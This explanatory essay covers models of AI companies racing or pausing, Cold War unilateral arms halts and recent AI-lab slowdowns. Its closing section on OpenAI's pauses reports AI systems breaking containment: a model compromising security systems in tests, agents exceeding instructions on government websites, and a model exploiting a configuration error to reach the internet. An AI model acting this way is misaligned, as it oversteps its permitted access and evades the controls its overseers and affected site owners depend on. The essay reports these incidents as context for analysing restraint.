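Once rivals can react to each other, restraint depends on how soon each learns what the other has done. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) examines how fast news of a stop has to travel. Their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) examines how long a breach can stay hidden before an agreement collapses.

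### Waiting for news of a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two identical companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only further development risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, so once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

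When each company would learn immediately that the other had stopped, both stop by the point where continuing alone would gain too little to justify the risk. Slow news weakens this restraint, because a company that stops is stuck with its current technology while its unaware rival keeps improving, takes its customers and prolongs the danger. If the disaster will probably happen before the rival learns of the stop, stopping gives up profit and does very little to prevent the disaster. When each company expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither stops first, so both race until the disaster happens.

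Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard rate of 1. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, so here a disaster takes one unit of time on average. Progress raises a company's own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If news of a stop takes two units of time on average, their formulas give these values, in multiples of current profit per unit of time:

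| What happens | Value to the company |
| --- | --- |
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| The rival stops, and the company races until it hears | 5.5 |
| The company stops, and the rival races until it hears | 3.2 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever, but stopping second is better still, so each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop. Faster news weakens this temptation. If news takes a tenth of a unit of time to arrive, stopping second is worth 9.5 and stopping first 8.9, while every moment that neither stops still risks losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news travels fast enough, the companies pass the safe stopping point only briefly, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the news delay.

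In this example, racing forever becomes self-sustaining only when news takes an average of more than 15 units of time to arrive. At that point, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile even at such low odds because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

### When faster news makes things worse

These results assume that each company is sure the other would stop if it knew that its rival had. Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival will never stop, whatever it learns. They call such a rival "crazy", but a company that sincerely thought the danger was tiny would behave in the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of two units, there are three zones:

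- **Low trust, below about 9%:** both companies always race forever.
- **Medium trust, from 9% to 17%:** two willing companies may stop together straight away, but they may also race forever, because neither dares to stop first.
- **High trust, above 17%:** stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise probably hold out. If trust is 50%, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 4%.

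Faster news shifts the boundaries in opposite directions. Suppose trust, the probability that the rival is willing to stop, is about 8%, or odds of 11 to 1 against. If the rival never stops, stopping is worth 0.44 less than racing. Stopping therefore makes sense only if it is worth at least 4.8 (11 times 0.44) more than racing when the rival is willing to stop.

| Average time for news to arrive | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing forever | Result |
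| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.2 | They can stop together |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | One can afford to stop first |

When news is slow, a company that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will probably be too late, so two willing companies can both stop on an agreed date. When news takes one unit of time, waiting does little enough harm that each company prefers to see the other stop first. But the news is still too slow for either to risk going first, so both keep racing. Once the delay falls to half a unit, a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to respond quickly enough.

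Moderately better monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement to stop on a fixed date without making anyone willing to go first. Even instant news can't fully replace trust. With trust at 8%, it guarantees only that two willing companies have at most about a 30% chance of racing forever.

This problem arises only at very low levels of trust, because the example assumes an extreme danger. With a hazard rate of 0.55 instead of 1 and the same two-unit delay, a company needs 44% trust before it will stop first, up from 17%. Real delays may also be short by the model's standards. If full-speed racing would lead to disaster in two years on average, a six-month delay is only a quarter of a unit. But AI companies could take longer than the usual deployment lag to notice that a rival had stopped, since the rival could go on releasing AI systems it had already trained. In the model, news that a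 rival has stopped is unmistakable once it arrives.

### A slowdown that companies can reverse

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company's technology is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, the hazard rate is λ, which is constant in the simplest version of the model. Pacing means that both companies stay at the level safety research has reached and advance with it at speed g.

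Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. When λ is below this amount, the danger is too small to justify slowing down, and pacing can't last. When λ is above (1 − g)α, a company would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer self-sustaining. Between those two values, either pacing or racing can last, and both companies would be better off pacing.

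If one company is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may hold back until it does, after which both limit their pace. The leader gives up its lead in return for lasting restraint, so it waits only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the rival keeps racing instead, the leader that waited ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A leader whose technology is already far above the safety line doesn't wait, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger before safety research caught up.

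### The critical deployment lag

So far the companies can see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that an internal model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a deployment lag, L. Each company keeps pacing until it sees its rival break the agreement, and then it races forever. A company that cheats can therefore run at top speed for a time L before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can never close that lead because both companies then move at top speed.

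Their Proposition 4 says when pacing can survive. With a constant hazard rate, there are three cases:

- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** pacing can't survive any lag.
- **λ from (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α:** pacing can survive only if L is no longer than a critical lag.
- **λ at or above (1 − g)α:** pacing can survive any lag.

If the hazard rate rises as technology moves further above the safety line, the proposition instead uses an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the line equally valuable.

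At the critical lag, racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. With a discount rate r, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Let a = r + λ − α + βg and b = r + λ − α + β. Racing in secret is then worth

**(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b**

The first part is what the cheater gains while its rival is still holding back, and the second is what it gains after both start racing.

As an illustration, not an estimate for any AI company, let α be 0.5, β 0.3, g 0.5 and r 0.3. Pacing is then worth 5. If λ is 0.15 and a breach comes to light after a lag of L, racing in secret is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), which is 4 with no lag, 4.6 with a lag of 1 and 5.6 with a lag of 3. Racing in secret becomes worth more than pacing at a lag of about 1.8, so pacing can last only if breaches come to light sooner than that.

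| Hazard rate above the safety line | Chance of disaster within one unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.10 | Below 10% | None |
| 0.15 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 or more | 22% or more | Any |

Pacing can survive longer periods of hidden progress when the technology is more dangerous, because a company that cheats has less time to benefit from its lead before disaster strikes. Faster safety research also helps, because companies would give up less growth by pacing together, and a cheat would build a smaller lead before its rival noticed. With λ at 0.15, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the critical lag from 1.8 to 4.2, and with g at 0.7 pacing can survive any lag.

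The length of the critical lag in months depends on the unit of time in the example. If the unit is a year, the critical lag of 1.8 units is about 22 months, far longer than the six weeks to six months for which developers have kept well-known models private. If the unit is a quarter, the critical lag is about five and a half months, which a lag like GPT-4's would exceed. Estimating it for real developers would require knowing how quickly profits respond to progress and how dangerous the next models are.

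A short lag also doesn't guarantee restraint. For every value of L, the model has an equilibrium in which both companies race because each expects the other to. Faster disclosure, for example through embedded evaluators, can make pacing possible, but each company still has to expect the other to pace itself.

Learning about a rival's progress sooner never makes restraint harder here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rival betrays it, so it has less reason to wait for proof before slowing down. That favours starting with a reversible slowdown when trust is low.

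### More than two companies

Both papers consider only two companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping extends to any number of companies when everyone sees a stop immediately. Extending it is harder when there are delays and doubts, because everyone remains in danger if even one company never stops. If a company is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 66% sure that all four will.

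In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models any number of labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The labs race from AI that can automate the programming behind AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable.

| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
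| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is mostly an assumption, so the model's results are the comparisons with the other rows. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition until three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities. A lab counts only its share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as labs join, while each extra lab is another rival to beat to the prize. The model assumes that extra labs don't change the industry's total danger if all labs spend the same share of their computing power on capabilities. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may race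 less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated for up to five labs.

Gan also finds that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. If one of two equally matched labs slows down slightly, the other slows too. With five labs, the others slow only if the prize is more than 15 times what each lab would have without winning it, and otherwise they speed up. This supports the fear that if one American company slows down alone, its rivals will speed up to catch it. But the labs in this model each choose a fixed research share and can't punish a rival that breaks a promise, so the model can't show whether five companies could sustain a slowdown by watching each other.

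In Gan's model, secrecy makes the race worse for a different reason. If labs published every capabilities finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set without having to agree on one. If a lab delays publication, it keeps a head start for the length of the delay, so labs still race to some extent. The model doesn't account for the help that immediate publication would also give foreign rivals.

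### A danger that nobody can measure

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the companies know the hazard rate and agree on it, though real developers neither know it nor agree on it. In the worked example, a company that estimates the hazard rate at 0.05 will race at any lag, even if its rival estimates it at 0.15 and wants to pace. Shortening the lag wouldn't help, because the companies disagree about whether restraint would gain them anything. They would need better evidence about the danger.

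Uncertainty about the danger can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. But the advantage of being first can push them to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar, as frontier developers' are. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes only works if the industry survives them, and the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models ends everyone's profits.

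The results also depend on whether the danger ends when development stops, as *Racing to Ruin* assumes. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing AI models remain dangerous, a company's decision to stop depends on how fast the danger is growing. If the danger is high but steady, the company has no reason to stop, since stopping wouldn't reduce it. Such a danger could even prolong the race, because companies that already expect a disaster have less to lose.

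*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that internal models are harmless until their developer deploys them. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved unreleased OpenAI models, shows that this isn't true. In the example with λ at 0.15, if technology becomes dangerous as soon as a company has it, and companies pace their internal models accordingly, a cheat has to survive the whole lag before it earns anything extra. Racing in secret is then never worth more than 4, so pacing can survive any lag. The lag threatens pacing most when companies treat their internal models as safe, whether or not they are. But the mathematical model caps a cheat's speed at 1, while a real developer could use its hidden models to speed up its own research and build a larger lead before anyone noticed.

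### False alarms, outsiders and motives

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies eventually see exactly what their rivals did. Real companies can be mistaken, as OpenAI was when it believed others had solved Navier–Stokes. If companies raced forever after any sign of cheating, one false rumour could end a slowdown that everyone was respecting. Waiting for confirmation would reduce that risk, but it would lengthen the effective lag and give a real cheat more time.

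Neither paper includes a government that can punish cheating, but even a modest penalty might deter it. With λ at 0.15 and a lag of 3, racing in secret is worth 5.6 and pacing is worth 5, so a penalty of about 11% of the value of pacing would remove the incentive to cheat. If the lag were 5, the penalty would have to be about 27%. But a rival that the government can't punish, such as a Chinese developer outside a deal between American companies, would keep pushing the technology past the safety line even if the others kept their promises.

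Finally, the companies in the model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only through the profit they lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. Some AI developers may care about that harm, though Tan's saviour premium could still lead the most confident of them to race.

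## What happened when states stopped first

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, stopping first makes sense only if the rival will notice and may want to follow. At least four times between 1958 and 1991, the United States or the Soviet Union halted part of its own arms program without waiting for a treaty, and the other had to decide how to respond.

### The test moratorium, 1958–61

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first, although it was behind the United States. It announced the halt at the end of March 1958. That month, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the White House that it expected the United States to lead in nearly every size of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, so a test ban would preserve important American advantages. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects the declassified American records.

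The United States followed without trusting Moscow. State Department analysts suspected that the Soviets saw a ban as an easy way to stop other countries from getting the bomb. But fallout had made testing unpopular around the world, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through some last tests in September and October and then stopped.

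Scientists from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. American officials soon lost confidence in the underground figure. An Air Force analysis suggested that far more small earthquakes resembled explosions than the scientists had assumed, and Eisenhower's science adviser estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 such earthquakes a year. Inspectors who visited 20 of them at random would have had about a 1% chance of reaching the site of any one secret test. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

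In April 1961 the CIA's director told President Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". A month later, some American scientists and defence officials wanted to resume testing "because we don't know what others will do", which is the argument for precautionary racing. An expert panel saw no urgent need to resume, since the United States would keep some superiority for a while without tests. Kennedy still told his advisers in early August that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

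Kennedy didn't have to resume testing first, because Khrushchev did. On 30 August, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House (1961) condemned a Soviet decision to resume testing as "in utter disregard of the desire of mankind" for a slower arms race. The Soviet Union tested three weapons within about five days, so it had evidently prepared in advance. Kennedy wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but his officials couldn't arrange a large test before mid-September. The test they held on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere didn't resume until the following April.

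A Soviet diplomat explained the decision to end the freeze as a reaction to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. By his count, the Soviet Union had held 70 tests and the United States nearly 200. The freeze had kept the Soviet Union behind, and its generals had been pressing Khrushchev to end it. Khrushchev also disliked the idea of a verified ban because inspections would have exposed the bluff behind the missile gap. He wrote in his memoirs that if he had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

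The United States kept its nuclear lead despite stopping tests for almost three years. In December 1961, after the Soviets had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage. They thought the Soviets could take that advantage within two or three years if the Americans continued to hold no tests in the atmosphere.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

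On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new test ban talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. The Soviets could easily check this promise because open-air explosions are hard to hide. The Americans also gave up little by making it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pointed out a year earlier that an atmospheric ban would let them continue testing underground without worrying that the Soviets were cheating.

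The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let the state-controlled press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which would need no inspectors. The United States had suggested such a ban several times since 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it outright until that spring. Negotiators met on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later.

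The speed of the Soviet response suggests that Osgood's strategy worked, but the Arms Control Association notes that Khrushchev had already accepted the proposal for high-level talks. The Cuban missile crisis had also made both governments more eager for a treaty. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and wanted to isolate it, and he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that a ban would help Moscow call China to account when China tested its first bomb. Kennedy's speech also called for a general easing of tensions, so nobody can separate the effect of the halt from that of his tone.

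The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. An AI company would do something similar if it paused its releases, which rivals can see, but kept training models out of their sight. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only on certain conditions. Until 1993, the government met these conditions by keeping ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of $1.6–3 billion.

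France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

### The renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

The United States was ahead in biological weapons when it gave them up, and its rival then sped up its own programme. President Nixon renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969, just when the American programme had matured after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile and kept only defensive research.

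The Soviet programme was making little progress at the time. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress modern genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology. One scientist who worked on the programme said the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains how it instead became by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world, using genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more drug-resistant. The Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but continued the programme in secret.

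Soviet officials could see part of what the Americans had done. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories with a small delegation as the National Cancer Institute was taking them over. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings looked much as the army had left them.

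But touring the old laboratories couldn't prove that the work hadn't moved elsewhere. Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon's order claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies. The claim had some basis, since before 1969 the American programme had awarded 288 contracts to 73 educational institutions and 440 to 181 companies.

It is harder to tell who in Moscow believed this. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists. KGB officers had told all of them at briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, and some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Their accounts are good evidence of what the state told its staff but weak evidence of what the leaders thought, because none of the scientists had the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of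 the KGB and military intelligence had seen reports that the American programme had ended. They may not have passed these on, and military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities in ways that helped generals get money.

American intelligence also fed the suspicion. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, falsely told Moscow that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, but say only that it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their conclusion that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of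 an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. The Soviet leadership expanded its biological work in January 1973, around the time it received false reports, but it had already approved the expansion by then.

Better proof that the Americans had stopped might not have prevented the expansion. Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision, and fear of American work appears only as part of one of them, an argument that scientists used to win over the leadership. The others are about Soviet conditions and ambitions:

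- The existing programme gave supporters of expansion an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry provided cover.
- The military wanted almost any new Western technology.
- Its planners thought the new weapons could be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- The programme would probably stay secret.

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

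Nixon's decision may have briefly helped the Soviet officials who thought biological weapons were useless, since the Americans seemed to have reached the same conclusion. Zilinskas thinks Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably answered that the Americans were lying. His opponents would have found this hard to disprove. The Soviet decision files are still closed, so this account is a reconstruction.

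The Americans couldn't see how their rival had responded either. No scientist defected from the Soviet programme until 1989, about 18 years after the leadership had approved the expansion. The United States could withstand the mistake because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI leader that fell behind might have no comparable protection.

### The nuclear withdrawals of autumn 1991

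On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced deep cuts in American tactical nuclear weapons, such as battlefield artillery shells, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Koch (2018) calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal" in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with large cuts of his own. Bush announced further steps on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

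Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before the announcement to ask for his reaction. According to Koch, Gorbachev was cautious but positive and approved Bush's plan to sound optimistic in public about the Soviet response. Bush therefore took much less risk than a leader who stops without warning. His private call fits Bidgood and Revill's advice better than Osgood's rule about surprise.

Gorbachev also needed little persuading, since Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Some of Bush's senior officials thought tactical nuclear weapons had little value. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to ban ship-launched cruise missiles since the mid-1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. The Eastern bloc had broken up by then, so battlefield weapons in Europe had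 lost much of their purpose. Neither side had a clear lead in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was collapsing politically and would dissolve in less than three months.

The pledges were public but had no inspection system, so each government had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's reports. Both still acted. But the secret Soviet biological programme was still running while Gorbachev was matching Bush's nuclear cuts. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, but the defence ministry kept its institutes closed to outsiders even after Russia had promised to let American and British officials in.

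### The four halts compared

The judgements in this table are approximate, especially those about cost and about what the rival wanted.

| What stopped | Could the rival observe it? | Was it costly? | Could it be reversed quickly? | Did the rival want restraint anyway? | What the rival did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 (Soviet Union first) | Yes, except small underground tests | Moderately | Yes | Partly | The US joined after seven months; the Soviets resumed in 1961 |
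| Atmospheric tests, 1963 (US first) | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Largely | Signed a treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 (US first) | Only the destruction of known stocks and sites | Moderately | No | Apparently not | Expanded its own programme in secret |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 (US first) | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Yes | Announced matching cuts in eight days |

In both cases where restraint lasted, the rival already had its own reasons to want restraint. None of the four cases is a clear example of a halt persuading a government that had wanted to race. This pattern is less certain than it seems, though, because historians judge what a government wanted partly by what it later did.

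According to the theory of reassurance, a halt should be more convincing when the state gives up more by stopping, but the United States gave up little in the two halts that worked best. Its halt to biological weapons work was the hardest to reverse and got the worst response. This doesn't refute the theory, because Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 needed little convincing, while Soviet officials in the early 1970s could always suspect that the Americans had hidden the real programme.

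Four cases are also far too few to estimate how often a halt leads to lasting restraint. If halts succeeded only a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 26% chance of two or more successes in four attempts. If they succeeded three-quarters of the time, the chance of two or fewer would also be about 26%. These calculations assume that the cases are independent, although all four involved the same two countries.

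The superpowers were also mostly reacting to weapons they could count or tests they could detect. American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet test of 1961 almost at once. AI research is more like biological research, because it goes on in ordinary buildings, has civilian uses and can continue in secret after a public halt. But AI companies can learn about each other in ways that Soviet weapons scientists could not, such as by hiring each other's staff.

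Politics that had little to do with the halts also affected how they turned out. The Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China helped bring about the 1963 treaty, and the break-up of the Eastern bloc helped bring about the withdrawals of 1991. The Berlin crisis helped to end the moratorium, but Kennedy already meant to resume testing, and the United States might have broken the moratorium itself if Khrushchev had waited a few more months.

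## How AI companies have responded to each other's slowdowns and warnings

Slowdowns at AI companies involve the rivals that an AI leader actually faces. They have lasted days, weeks or months, while the Cold War halts lasted months or years. Outsiders know about the AI slowdowns mainly from what the companies chose to announce, whereas historians have read many of the Cold War records.

### Chatbots that stayed private in 2022

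In 2022, at least two companies had chatbots they had not released to the public. Google had demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but let outsiders try it only in small, controlled trials. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by mid-2022. It used Claude for safety research but didn't release it, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

OpenAI knew about Google's LaMDA, but Google's caution didn't stop it from releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic's caution may even have backfired. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to launch ChatGPT first. If so, they reacted to Anthropic's model without knowing that Anthropic was holding it back. OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 for release, so the rumour probably brought public chatbots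 forward by months at most.

Google then gave up its own restraint. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December, and it opened a chatbot called Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month that Anthropic released Claude. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google was unprepared, even though it should have had a head start of years because it had developed the underlying technology itself. Neither Google nor Anthropic had offered to keep waiting if others did, so OpenAI had no such offer to reciprocate.

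### The 2023 pause letter

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading developer announced a pause.

In April Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He added that it was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had ignored. Rivals couldn't check whether OpenAI was training GPT-5. Even if they believed Altman, they could infer little about whether the company was slowing down, because a developer that has just finished one big model may need many months of research before it starts the next.

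A week later Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind, and in May it said it was training Gemini. Altman's remark almost certainly didn't cause the merger, because a company of that size doesn't plan one in a week. ChatGPT's success is a more likely reason. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it in July. By November Altman was saying that OpenAI had begun work on GPT-5.

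### Anthropic's restricted model, April 2026

Rivals had much more to react to when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations could use it for defence, according to mythos.one.

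Anthropic withheld the model but publicly described what it could do. Anthropic also wrote that the model's skill at security came directly from its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Rivals could infer that their own general-purpose models would soon become good at hacking too, and such a warning can spur them to catch up.

A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, trained to be more willing to help with security work. It also expanded a programme that gives people who verify their identity easier access to its models for such work. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". But OpenAI had launched the access programme in February, before news of Mythos leaked in March. The leak may have given OpenAI several weeks rather than one to prepare the new version, so its release could still have been a reaction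 to Mythos.

OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen chosen organisations, while OpenAI was widening access. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of a model already on sale. Rivals also had little time to exploit Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement.

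### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

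A second concern prolonged the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. That policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

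Smaller-scale training went ahead under stricter controls after the two-week pause, and work on products and some other research continued. But on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The new safeguards will also keep using computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

OpenAI reported safer behaviour after the two-week pause. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The pause can't explain much of this improvement, since OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running lines of work.

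In September OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. A later Reuters article, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

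Outsiders learned about these pauses late:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | When outsiders found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | For two weeks following the July breach | Altman mentioned a training pause in July; details came on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | They heard of the hold on 18 August and of the restart on 1 September |
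| Training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | They heard of the pause by 26 September and of the restart around 24 October |

The dates in the last row come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which says the pause lasted 11 days. Condon dates the decision to about 25 September, which would make the pause closer to six days. On either account, anyone relying on the news would have believed OpenAI was still paused for about three weeks after it had restarted. A rival that had also paused, on condition that OpenAI stayed paused, would have held back about three weeks longer than OpenAI did, unless it heard about the restart from staff or suppliers.

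President Trump responded in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China by a lot. He treated a large lead as a reason to keep going, whereas people who race as a precaution usually worry that their lead might be small.

### A quiet August

August was a good time for OpenAI's competitors to try to overtake it, but Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused". In his view, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back, although no formal agreement required them to. He saw this as something like the part of a motor race when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake.

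He considered several explanations. The companies might be frightened by what their newest models could do, or they might have run out of computing power. They might also want to shut out competitors or control spending before selling shares to the public. Security incidents had also alarmed the companies. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes recent disclosures of such incidents involving AI from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. The companies may have slowed down in response to this news rather than to one another.

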